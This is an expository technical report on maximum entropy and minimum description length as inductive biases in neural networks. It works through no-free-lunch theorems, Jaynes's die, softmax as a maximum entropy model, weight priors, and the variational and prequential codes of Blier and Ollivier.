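# Maximum entropy and minimum description length as inductive biases, and whether they lead neural networks to reason

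## What inductive bias, entropy and description length mean

Maximum entropy and minimum description length are two principles for choosing among explanations that fit the same data equally well. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle in 1957 for assigning a probability to everything a system might do when we know only a few facts about it. Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978, based on the idea that the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Many researchers expect these principles to explain why a neural network trained on examples sometimes learns a general procedure when it could have memorised the answers.

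An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learner has one, and a very small example shows why.

### Why data alone cannot settle what to learn

A device that reads three bits and outputs one bit has eight possible inputs. Each input could produce a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions the device could compute. If we learn the correct output for five of the inputs, each answer halves the number of candidates, leaving eight. These eight functions all fit the data perfectly and differ only in how they fill in the three missing outputs.

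| Input | Correct output | Rule A: at least one bit is 1 | Rule B: an odd number of bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | unknown | 1 | 0 |

Rules A and B both look sensible, but they disagree on every input the training data doesn't cover. More data would decide between them in this example. But there are far more possible photographs or sentences than any training set contains, so realistic problems always leave some inputs uncovered.

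Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use a similar example to explain results that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Their learner predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features. Whatever a learner guesses for the three blanks in the example above, it will get none wrong in one of the eight remaining cases, one wrong in three cases, two wrong in three cases, and all three wrong in one case, so its average error is 1/2. The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any finite problem. Averaged over all possible labelings with equal weight, every learner has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen, and with two labels that error is 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, explain that this is because, if all labelings are equally likely,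 the labels of the seen inputs do not change the probabilities for an unseen input.

The theorem is correct, but its assumption of equal weighting is strange. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who held it would, after a thousand years of blue skies, think a green sky just as likely tomorrow as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that the equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their criticism does not affect the weaker claim that any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data must contain a bias. How well the procedure does depends on how well its bias suits the problems it is applied to. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives an exact formula for this dependence, as a product of two lists of numbers indexed by all the possible target functions.

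Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that compressibility is common to real data, whereas almost all labelings drawn at random are incompressible. They used trained networks to compress the labels of a range of tabular and image datasets, and in most cases the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list of them. If these datasets are typical, a bias towards compressible explanations should help a learner across many subjects.

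### Entropy, and why a prior is also a code

The theory comes from Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and its unit is the bit. One bit picks out one of two equally likely possibilities, two bits one of four, and three bits one of eight. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to report, so an event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and an event of probability 1/1000 takes about 10. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, while the lengths of the messages reporting them add. Shannon gives the example that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one.

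Entropy is the average of this cost over everything that might happen:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A good code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a long message into letters without separators. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every letter the same length. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits, and no prefix code can have a shorter average length. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

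Jaynes turned this measure into a rule for choosing probabilities. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. If we know only that there are four letters, each gets a probability of 1/4. If we then learn that A turns up half the time, A gets 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each, with an entropy of about 1.79 bits. The source in the last paragraph also satisfies this constraint, but its entropy is lower because it assumes a difference between B and C without evidence. The rule is thus a bias towards assuming as little as possible beyond the constraints, and the distribution it selects depends on which constraints we include.

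The codeword lengths of a prefix code can also be converted into probabilities, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence between lengths and probabilities the most important observation in the tutorial. It applies to hypotheses as well as to letters. A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and a prior of 1/8 on a hypothesis is equivalent to a 3-bit codeword for it.

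In the three-bit example, a prior that treats all 256 functions alike gives each a description length of 8 bits, so the eight functions that remain after five labels are tied. A learner that gave rule A a prior of 1/8 and rule B a prior of 1/64 would describe them in 3 bits and 6 bits, and it would pick rule A. Giving some hypotheses shorter descriptions means giving others longer ones, since at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

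### The two-part code

MDL applies the same accounting to hypothesis and data together. A two-part code is a message that first states a model and then states the data with that model's help. Its length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) is the number needed for the data D once the receiver has H. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total.

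One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other visible pattern. If the hypothesis is a fair coin, stating it takes almost no bits, but encoding the data takes 10,000. Using a copy of the sequence as the hypothesis also takes about 10,000 bits, nearly all of them to state the hypothesis. If exactly a fifth of the bits are 1s, a biased coin needs about 14 bits to state the number of 1s and about 7,219 to encode the data, or roughly 7,230 in total. The biased coin is therefore the best of the three under MDL because its total description is the shortest. The copy loses even though it fits the data perfectly, which is why the principle appeals to people who worry about memorisation in neural networks.

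Grünwald describes MDL's preference for short models as a strategy for learning from limited data and denies that it is a claim that the world is simple. For instance, when the true curve is exponential and the candidates are polynomials, MDL first selects a low-degree polynomial, then moves to higher degrees as the data accumulate.

A more serious difficulty is that L(H) depends on the code. A hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. A network with millions of weights has no obvious code.

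### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

One way to limit the arbitrariness is to allow every description that a computer could follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it or, if the object is a function, computes it. A string of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 has low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near 10,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The chance that such a record can be compressed by more than 20 bits is under one in a million.

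An object's complexity depends on the programming language, but its complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This is the invariance theorem. It holds because anyone can write an interpreter for one language in the other, and putting that interpreter in front of a program lets it run in the other language. The constant becomes negligible for long strings, but for small objects it can determine whether one is much simpler than another. For example, rule A in the table above is much shorter than rule B in a language built from AND, OR and NOT, but the two are about equally long in a language that also has a symbol for "exactly one of these two".

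Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then use it to search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity is greater than the search program's own length. But the search program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be shorter than the string's shortest description, which is a contradiction. So no program can compute the complexity of every string. In practice, compressing an object gives only an upper bound on its complexity, and people have to work with that bound.

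Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used program length to set prior probabilities. In the modern form of the Solomonoff prior, the weight of a string x is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate. The weight can be pictured as the chance that a universal computer fed coin tosses produces output beginning with x.

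The no-free-lunch theorem fails under this prior. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2 under it, though they call the result extremely weak and note that not every unequal prior has this effect. They also give an example of how a preference for short programs can go wrong. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label of each is its first bit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that start with 0, every label in it is 0. The simplest rule that fits is then probably "always answer 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If the training inputs are chosen at random, the same preference very likely leads to the right rule.

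### Networks, training and reasoning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is a code length, up to a change of units, and Goldblum and colleagues use that fact to turn trained networks into compressors. Ordinary training therefore reduces L(D|H), the data's share of the two-part code, but the loss has no term for L(H). Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and if training does favour those with short descriptions, something other than this loss must be the cause. *Inductive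 Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists several sources of inductive bias, including the architecture, extra penalty terms in the loss, and unintended side effects of the optimisation method.

There is a solid argument that short rules predict well. A rule that is often wrong is unlikely to get through many random tests by luck, and since short rules are few, luck has few chances. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the standard result. If a learner returns the shortest rule that fits n independent samples, and that rule is L bits long, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

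(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.7%. But the guarantee covers only new samples from the same source as the training data, so two rules can both satisfy it and still give different answers on inputs from anywhere else.

This report uses "reasoning" to mean reaching an answer by a multi-step procedure that also works on cases unlike those in training. Goyal and Bengio use two equations to contrast rules that keep working in new conditions with rules that may not. E = mc² should hold whatever else changes, while "output grows by 5% a year" may describe one country well for a time and then fail.

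Experimenters test for such procedures by giving a network cases that differ from those it was trained on. They may train it on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on new combinations, or test length generalisation by training it to add five-digit numbers and testing it on ten-digit ones. They may also give it puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where each puzzle has its own rule and only a few worked examples. All these tests score only the network's answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about the steps that produced them. However, a memorised table would fail these tests, and so would many shortcuts, which are simple rules that predict most training labels but did not generate them.

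"Always answer 0" in Lattimore and Hutter's example is such a shortcut, and a learner that followed MDL faithfully would probably choose it. For neural networks, the first question is whether training by gradient descent has either maximum entropy or minimum description length as an inductive bias. The second is whether that bias, if it exists, leads the networks to reason.

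## The maximum entropy principle inside a neural network

The maximum entropy principle gives the formula for a neural network's usual output layer, justifies a common penalty on large weights, and supports treating all weight settings as equally likely before training. All three follow from one calculation, which is easiest to see with a die.

### Jaynes's die

Suppose someone throws a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. Jaynes used this problem to show how his maximum entropy rule assigns a probability to each face. The rule chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those with a mean of 4.5.

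Lagrange's method deals with constraints by adding each one to the quantity we are maximising, multiplied by an unknown number called a multiplier. If pₖ is the probability of face k, the expression is

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ − λ₀(Σ pₖ − 1) + λ(Σ k pₖ − 4.5)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pₖ is zero:

−ln pₖ − 1 − λ₀ + λk = 0

Rearranging gives pₖ = e^(λk) / Z, where Z, the sum of e^(λk) over the six faces, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The only unknown left is λ, which must be about 0.371 for the mean to be 4.5. Each face is then about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

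| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the general solution. If we know the averages of quantities f₁, f₂ and so on, the probability of x is proportional to exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …), with one multiplier for each average. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, follows the same steps for a gas whose average energy we know and gets the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

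Other dice also average 4.5. One shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, and its entropy is 2.16 bits. Jaynes argued for preferring the higher entropy by counting possible outcomes. About 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences of 1,000 throws have the proportions in the table as have those of this second die, and the ratio grows exponentially with the number of throws.

The table predicts the real proportions only if we have included every constraint that operates on the die. If the throws keep differing from the prediction, Jaynes concludes that another constraint is operating and that we should look for it. His example is Gibbs's work on classical physics, which predicted entropies higher than those of real matter. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels.

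### The softmax output layer

Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, applied the rule to predictions that depend on context. In their main example, an expert translates the English word "in" with one of five French phrases, and the model has to predict which one from the surrounding words. They describe the data through features, which are functions fᵢ(x, y) of a context x and an output y. A feature might equal 1 when the sentence mentions a month and the translation is "en", and 0 otherwise. Each constraint requires a feature to have the same average under the model as in the training data. The maximum entropy solution is

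p(y|x) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x, y)) / Z(x)

The last layer of a typical classification network computes the same formula. It multiplies the features from the layer below by weights to get a score for each label, then applies the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the results. The layer's weights are the Lagrange multipliers.

Training finds these multipliers without any entropy term in the loss. For each weight in the last layer, the slope of the usual loss is the feature's average under the model minus its average in the training data. When the slope reaches zero, the two averages are equal and the constraint holds. Berger and colleagues prove the general result: of all models with this exponential form, the one that makes the training data most probable is also the maximum entropy model under the constraints. (Reinforcement learning often adds an explicit entropy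 bonus, which is a separate use of the idea.)

The result takes the features as given. Berger and colleagues treat choosing them as a separate problem, with thousands or even millions of candidates, and note that maximum entropy is only a way to combine the features we choose. In a deep network the earlier layers learn the features, so the principle doesn't describe most of what the network learns.

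### When the features separate the labels

The principle has even less influence once the features separate the training labels perfectly, meaning that some setting of the last layer's weights gives the correct label the highest score on every training input. A score is a weighted sum of features, so a model that matches the training average of every feature must also match the average score that those weights give the correct labels. Because each correct label has the highest score for its input, the model can match that average only by giving every correct label a probability of 1. Only one set of predictions on the training inputs therefore satisfies the constraints, and its entropy is zero.

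The same is true of a die that must average exactly 6, because it has to show a six every time. No finite λ can give the other faces zero probability, since e^(λk) is never zero. *Tensor network representations of discrete maximum entropy distributions via mean polytopes* (2026) states that, in general, the solution has the exponential form only if the required averages lie strictly inside the region of possible averages. On the boundary, as Berger and colleagues note, the solution is a limit that the formula approaches but never reaches.

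Gradient descent does approach this limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for a softmax layer on separable data and a small enough learning rate, the loss goes to zero while the weights grow without bound. For almost all such datasets, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the boundary between labels as far as possible from the nearest training examples. So gradient descent still selects one of the boundaries that fit the data, but entropy on the training inputs can't explain which one, because they all give the same predictions on those inputs in the limit.

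Berger and colleagues did not have this problem, because their constraints were far from determining a single model. A large network can adjust its features until they separate the labels, and its predictions on new inputs then depend heavily on which features it has found. For example, in the three-bit device from the first section, rules A ("at least one bit is 1") and B ("an odd number of bits are 1") both fit the five known labels, and the labels for 011, 101 and 110 are still unknown. Each of the feature sets below allows a perfect fit to the five known labels.

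| Features available to the output layer | Prediction for 011, 101 and 110 |
|---|---|
| One feature for each possible input | Probability 1/2 for each label |
| The three bits and a constant | 1, as in rule A |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd, and a constant | 0, as in rule B |

With one feature for each input, the model is a memorised table. No constraint involves 011 or any other input missing from the data, so the highest-entropy prediction for these inputs is an even split. With the three bits as features, the constant must have a negative weight for 000 to come out as 0, and each bit must outweigh the constant on its own. Two bits together outweigh it by more, so any weights that fit the data give rule A. The last set of features can only lead to rule B.

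In *Understanding Deep Learning Generalization by Maximum Entropy*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2017) argue that a model generalises well when it adds as few assumptions as possible to the data, and that a deep network approximates such a model. They start with the problem of finding the prediction with the highest entropy given the input, under the constraint that inputs and predictions have the same joint distribution as inputs and labels. They prove that a softmax layer solves this problem if its features keep all the information in the input about the label and are independent of one another given the label. A hidden unit with a sigmoid output is a two-way softmax, so the same problem arises one layer down. They conclude that a deep network solves the maximum entropy problem recursively, and that its generalisation is therefore "guaranteed".

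The conclusion doesn't follow, because their constraint is too strong. It requires predictions to have the same joint distribution with the inputs as the labels do, which already fixes the probability of each label for every input in that distribution. Only one candidate is left, so maximising entropy changes nothing. A memorised table satisfies the constraint if the distribution is that of the training sample. If it is the true distribution over all inputs, imposing the constraint requires already knowing what the network is supposed to learn. Zheng and colleagues report no experiments that test whether trained networks meet their two conditions, and features that only identify each input would meet the first.

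Their starting point also conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem's lesson that every learner needs a bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) applies this lesson to deep networks and locates the bias in the prior.

### Two priors on the weights

A maximum entropy argument can also supply a prior over the weights. Suppose we assume only that a weight w has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The calculation for the die then gives a density proportional to exp(−λw²), where λ must equal 1/(2σ²) to match the assumed variance. This is the Gaussian, or bell curve. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) uses this argument to call a Gaussian the "least presumptuous prior" for a network's parameters. If we have no information about how the weights are related, the principle gives a prior in which they are independent.

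To use the prior in training, we look for the weights that are most probable given the data. This means minimising −ln P(D|w) − ln p(w), where the first term is the usual loss. The second term is, apart from a constant,

(w₁² + w₂² + …) / (2σ²)

which is a squared penalty on the weights. In plain gradient descent it has the same effect as weight decay, a training term that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The penalty can also be read as a code length. If σ is 1, a weight of 3 costs 4.5 natural units, or about 6.5 bits, more than a weight of 0 stated to the same precision.

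The constraint determines both the strength and the shape of the penalty. Halving σ makes the penalty four times as strong, and the maximum entropy principle doesn't determine σ. If we fixed the average absolute size of the weights instead of their variance, the same calculation would give a penalty proportional to |w|, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. So the Gaussian is the choice that assumes the least only if all we know about the weights is their variance, and it is hard to see how we could know that before training.

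If we know only that each weight lies in some range, the maximum entropy prior is uniform over that range. Every setting of the weights then has the same prior density, so the penalty disappears. But a uniform prior over weights need not be uniform over functions, since some functions can be computed by many more weight settings than others.

### The choice of reference measure

The standard objection to maximum entropy is that "uniform" depends on how we describe the possibilities. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w between −1 and 1. Under a uniform prior, the chance that w is within 0.1 of zero is 10%. A two-layer network that replaces w with the product of two weights a and b, each between −1 and 1, can compute exactly the same functions. But if a and b are independently uniform, the chance that their product is within 0.1 of zero is about 33%. Both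 priors have maximum entropy, the first over w and the second over a and b.

The same problem arises for whole networks. With no constraints, the maximum entropy prior over the 256 functions of the three-bit device gives each a probability of 1/256, which is the equal weighting that rules out learning in the no-free-lunch theorem. But a uniform prior over the weights of a network that computes those functions might allow a great deal of learning. Both priors are uniform, one over functions and the other over weights, so any advantage of the second comes from how the architecture maps weights to functions.

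Jaynes recognised the difficulty. For continuous quantities he replaced the usual entropy with

−∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

where m(x) is a reference measure, which states how densely the possibilities lie around x. The solution is the usual exponential multiplied by m(x). It no longer changes when we change coordinates, provided that we convert m along with everything else. With no constraints except a range, the solution is m itself, so choosing m amounts to choosing the prior for complete ignorance. Jaynes admitted that "the conclusions, evidently, will depend on which measure we adopt" and called this a shortcoming that had to be cleared up.

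He replied by deriving m from the symmetries of the problem. Suppose two people estimate the rate of the same random events using watches that run at different speeds, and neither knows anything about the time scale. Their problems are equivalent, so they should use the same prior. Only a density proportional to 1/rate keeps its form when we convert from one watch to the other. Similarly, if we know nothing about where a quantity is centred, we get a uniform density.

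This reply works when a problem has enough symmetry. Jaynes says that the symmetries determine the prior completely if they have as many free parameters as the problem does, and only partly if they have fewer. Neural networks have some symmetries. For example, if a hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, we can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the function. But a network with 100 inputs, 50 such hidden units and 10 outputs has 5,500 weights, not counting constants, and these rescalings have only 50 free parameters. They leave most of the prior undetermined, so Jaynes's method does not show that a uniform prior over weights is neutral.

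### Maximum entropy as the safest code

In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show how maximum entropy and minimum description length fit together, even though the first favours spread-out distributions and the second favours short messages. They develop a result that they credit to Topsøe in 1979. It concerns a game in which we choose a code for the outcomes, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution from all those that satisfy the constraints. We want the average message to be as short as possible, and the opponent wants it to be long. Under broad conditions, our best choice is the code built from the maximum entropy distribution.

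The proof is short when the constraints are averages. In the code for Jaynes's die, face k takes −log₂ pₖ bits, which is a constant minus 0.535k. The average length therefore depends only on the average of k, so every die with a mean of 4.5 takes an average of 2.33 bits per throw, which is also the entropy of the maximum entropy die. Any other code averages more than 2.33 bits if the opponent chooses the maximum entropy die, because the code designed for the true distribution has the shortest average length.

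The table gives the average number of bits per throw for three codes and three dice. Codes can reach these fractional averages by encoding many throws together.

| True die, with a mean of 4.5 | Code with equal lengths | Code designed for the second die | Maximum entropy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy die | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.33 |
| Six half the time, other faces a tenth each | 2.58 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
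| Only fours and fives, equally often | 2.58 | 3.32 | 2.33 |

The code designed for the second die does better when that die is the one rolled, and much worse when only fours and fives turn up. So the maximum entropy code is the safest of the three, though a learner with good reason to expect a particular die should use a different code. Grünwald and Dawid don't argue for or against planning for the worst case, and they warn that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

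Code length also suggests a way to choose constraints. If a maximum entropy model matches the averages in the data, the data's average code length under the model equals the model's entropy, so better constraints are those that lower the maximum entropy further. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025) reviews this rule, called minimax entropy, in a study of brain recordings. Models that matched only the mean and variance of total activity predicted that the neurons would switch between a quiet state and an active one, which the recordings contradicted, whereas models that matched the full distribution of activity along selected directions described more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus well.

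Minimax entropy alone would favor features that identify every training example, because these reduce the entropy to zero. MDL avoids this by also counting the bits needed to describe the features.

Applying maximum entropy to computer programs links the two principles in another way. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, Baez and Stay (2010) consider all the programs that eventually halt on a universal computer, written in a prefix code. If we fix the average program length and maximise entropy, the probability of each program is proportional to e^(−γ × length). This is the same formula as for the die, with program length replacing the number of spots. The sum of these weights is finite only if γ is at least ln 2. When γ equals ln 2, each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in the Solomonoff prior.

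The preference for simplicity comes from the constraint on program length, not from maximum entropy itself. Baez and Stay also constrain the average logarithm of a program's running time, which adds a factor that favours fast programs. Some preference among programs is unavoidable, though, because no prior can give infinitely many programs the same probability.

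## How the description length of a network is measured

A network with 76,000 weights is tiny by current standards, but storing its weights as 32-bit numbers takes about 2.4 million bits. MNIST, a standard set of images for testing networks, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Listing their labels takes only 199,000 bits. If a two-part code stores the weights this way, the list is the shorter description and the better choice under MDL, even if the network predicts every label perfectly.

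The usual reply is that 32 bits per weight is an inefficient code and that a better one may give a much shorter description. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) examines several attempts. One method, which engineers use to shrink networks for phones, deletes unimportant weights and rounds the rest, but the best MNIST figure the paper cites for it is still over 400,000 bits. Another method lets training move the weights only along 290 random directions, which a shared random seed can specify. The 290 coordinates take 9,280 bits, but the network gets only 90% of the digits right, and the 9,280 bits don't include those needed to correct its mistakes.

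### The variational code

As the last section showed, weight decay amounts to a simple code for weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) extends this link between small weights and simplicity to program length. But the weight-decay code uses the same precision for every weight, which *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) calls "a terrible waste of bits". If a small change in a weight hardly affects the predictions, a rough value is good enough, and each halving of the precision saves one bit.

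Their variational code sends a distribution over weights instead of exact values. The sender and receiver agree on a prior P for the weights. Training then produces a distribution Q, typically a Gaussian with its own mean and width for each weight. The total length is

L = E_Q[−log₂ P(D|w)] + KL(Q‖P)

The first term is the average number of bits needed for the data D when we draw the weights w from Q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)] under Q. It measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior.

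For example, suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with a mean of 1 takes 6.6 bits to describe if its standard deviation has to be 0.01, but only 1.2 bits if the network works just as well with a standard deviation of 0.5. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits, so a network with a million weights could have a very short description.

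It isn't obvious that anyone could really send a distribution this cheaply. Hinton and van Camp show how with the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990. It goes as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw an exact value w for each weight from Q. Drawing a value to within a small tolerance t uses −log₂ [t·Q(w)] random bits.
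2. The sender transmits w using a code based on the prior, which takes −log₂ [t·P(w)] bits.
3. The sender transmits the data with the help of the network that has these weights.
4. The receiver now has all the data, so the receiver can run the same training procedure and obtain Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out the random bits the sender used in the first step.

Those bits could be part of another message the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so we subtract them from the cost. The net cost of a weight is log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)], and its average is the KL divergence. The tolerance t cancels out, so it can be as small as we like.

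### Why a short description rewards high entropy

Splitting the KL divergence into two parts gives

L = E_Q[−log₂ P(D|w)] + E_Q[−log₂ P(w)] − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the weight distribution. Because of the minus sign, higher entropy means a shorter description. If two distributions have the same average cost for the data and the weights, MDL prefers the more spread-out one. So minimising the description length includes a maximum entropy problem, and the calculation used for Jaynes's die solves it. The best Q is proportional to P(w)·P(D|w), which is Bayes's rule. Hinton and van Camp point out that the same expression appears in physics as free energy, the average energy of a system minus its entropy.

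This entropy measures the spread of the distribution over weights, not the uncertainty of the predictions. Many different weight settings can give the same confident answer, and a wide distribution over such settings takes few bits to describe. Suppose a weight setting drawn from the prior has a 1 in 64 chance of fitting the training data perfectly. If Q is the prior restricted to the settings that fit, describing the weights takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, however many weights there are, and describing the data takes no further bits.

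The description length still depends heavily on the prior. The KL divergence is the negative of Jaynes's corrected entropy with the prior as the reference measure, so we again have to choose a reference measure. A poor prior gives good networks long descriptions.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights that had to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 training examples. They used a prior made of five Gaussians whose positions and widths changed during training. To score the network, they divided its squared error on 420 other molecules by the squared error from always guessing the average. Without any penalty on the weights, this ratio was 0.967, barely better than guessing the average. With the variational code it was 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from carefully tuned weight decay.

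They got this result only by counting 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually raising that share. When they counted all of it from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network always predicted roughly the average. This useless solution had the shortest total description they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. The problem seems more likely to be their way of describing the weights, since a better code might have given the useful network a shorter description than the useless one. The example shows that minimising a description length under a poor code can remove what a network has learned.

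Blier and Ollivier found a similar problem 25 years later. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and predicted worse than networks trained in the usual way. They suggest that the optimisation may fail to find the best Q, or that independent Gaussians may be a poor match for the true Bayesian distribution, though even the exact Bayesian code might be long. They doubt that the prior is the main cause, because they tried several and got similar results.

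### The prequential code

The prequential code encodes the labels without describing the network's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, inputs and training procedure, including its random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels, and both sides train on them. The sender then encodes the next labels using the trained network's predictions, both sides train again, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and an exact copy of the final network.

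In principle both sides should retrain after every label. This is too slow for large networks, so in practice they retrain after each block. For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in four equal blocks:

| Labels | Examples already used for training | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 501–750 | 500 | 0.3 | 75 |
| 751–1,000 | 750 | 0.1 | 25 |

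The total is 500 bits, half the length of a plain list. This total depends on how well the network predicts each block before training on it, so a network that memorises without generalising saves no bits. The number of weights is not part of the calculation.

Blier and Ollivier applied the prequential code to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits. The figures for stated weights leave out the bits needed to encode the data, so the totals are higher. Blier and Ollivier report both 22.2 and 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST.

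| Code | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199 | 166 |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks used to compute the prequential figures also classified 99.5% of new MNIST images and about 93% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. So a network with many weights can compress its training labels, and the puzzling figure of 2.4 million bits resulted from the coding method.

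Description length also distinguishes learning from memorising. Ordinary training can fit random labels perfectly, but such labels cannot be compressed. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational code as its loss, the information in the weights fell to zero. With the true labels, the weights accounted for about half of the total description length.

A weakness of the prequential code is that large networks can predict very badly after only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer bits for each new label than a plain list of labels did after 1,000 examples, but its total code remained longer than the list until about 5,000. Switching between networks as the data accumulate reduces the extra bits used early on.

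A more basic limitation is that a short prequential code doesn't identify a network's inductive bias, although it is good evidence that the bias suits the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that a "simple" model under this code is one that a network learns from few examples. The architecture and training procedure supply the inductive bias, but they are part of the shared starting point, so describing them adds almost nothing to the code's length. Blier and Ollivier got a much shorter code from one CIFAR-10 architecture when they added altered copies of the images and a technique called batch normalisation to its training.

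### Prequential regret

The 500 bits in the example describe both the labels and the final network. To separate the two, we run the final network on the training data again. Suppose it now needs 0.02 bits per label, or 20 bits in total. The difference, 500 − 20 = 480 bits, is the prequential regret, which Blier and Ollivier interpret as the information about the data that the trained weights contain.

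This is a plausible estimate, but there is no 480-bit message from which a receiver could rebuild the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the subtraction isn't rigorous. Both numbers are upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. For instance, if a better code could state the labels in 5 bits given the network, subtracting 20 would remove too much. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a short description of the network would run in a reasonable time.

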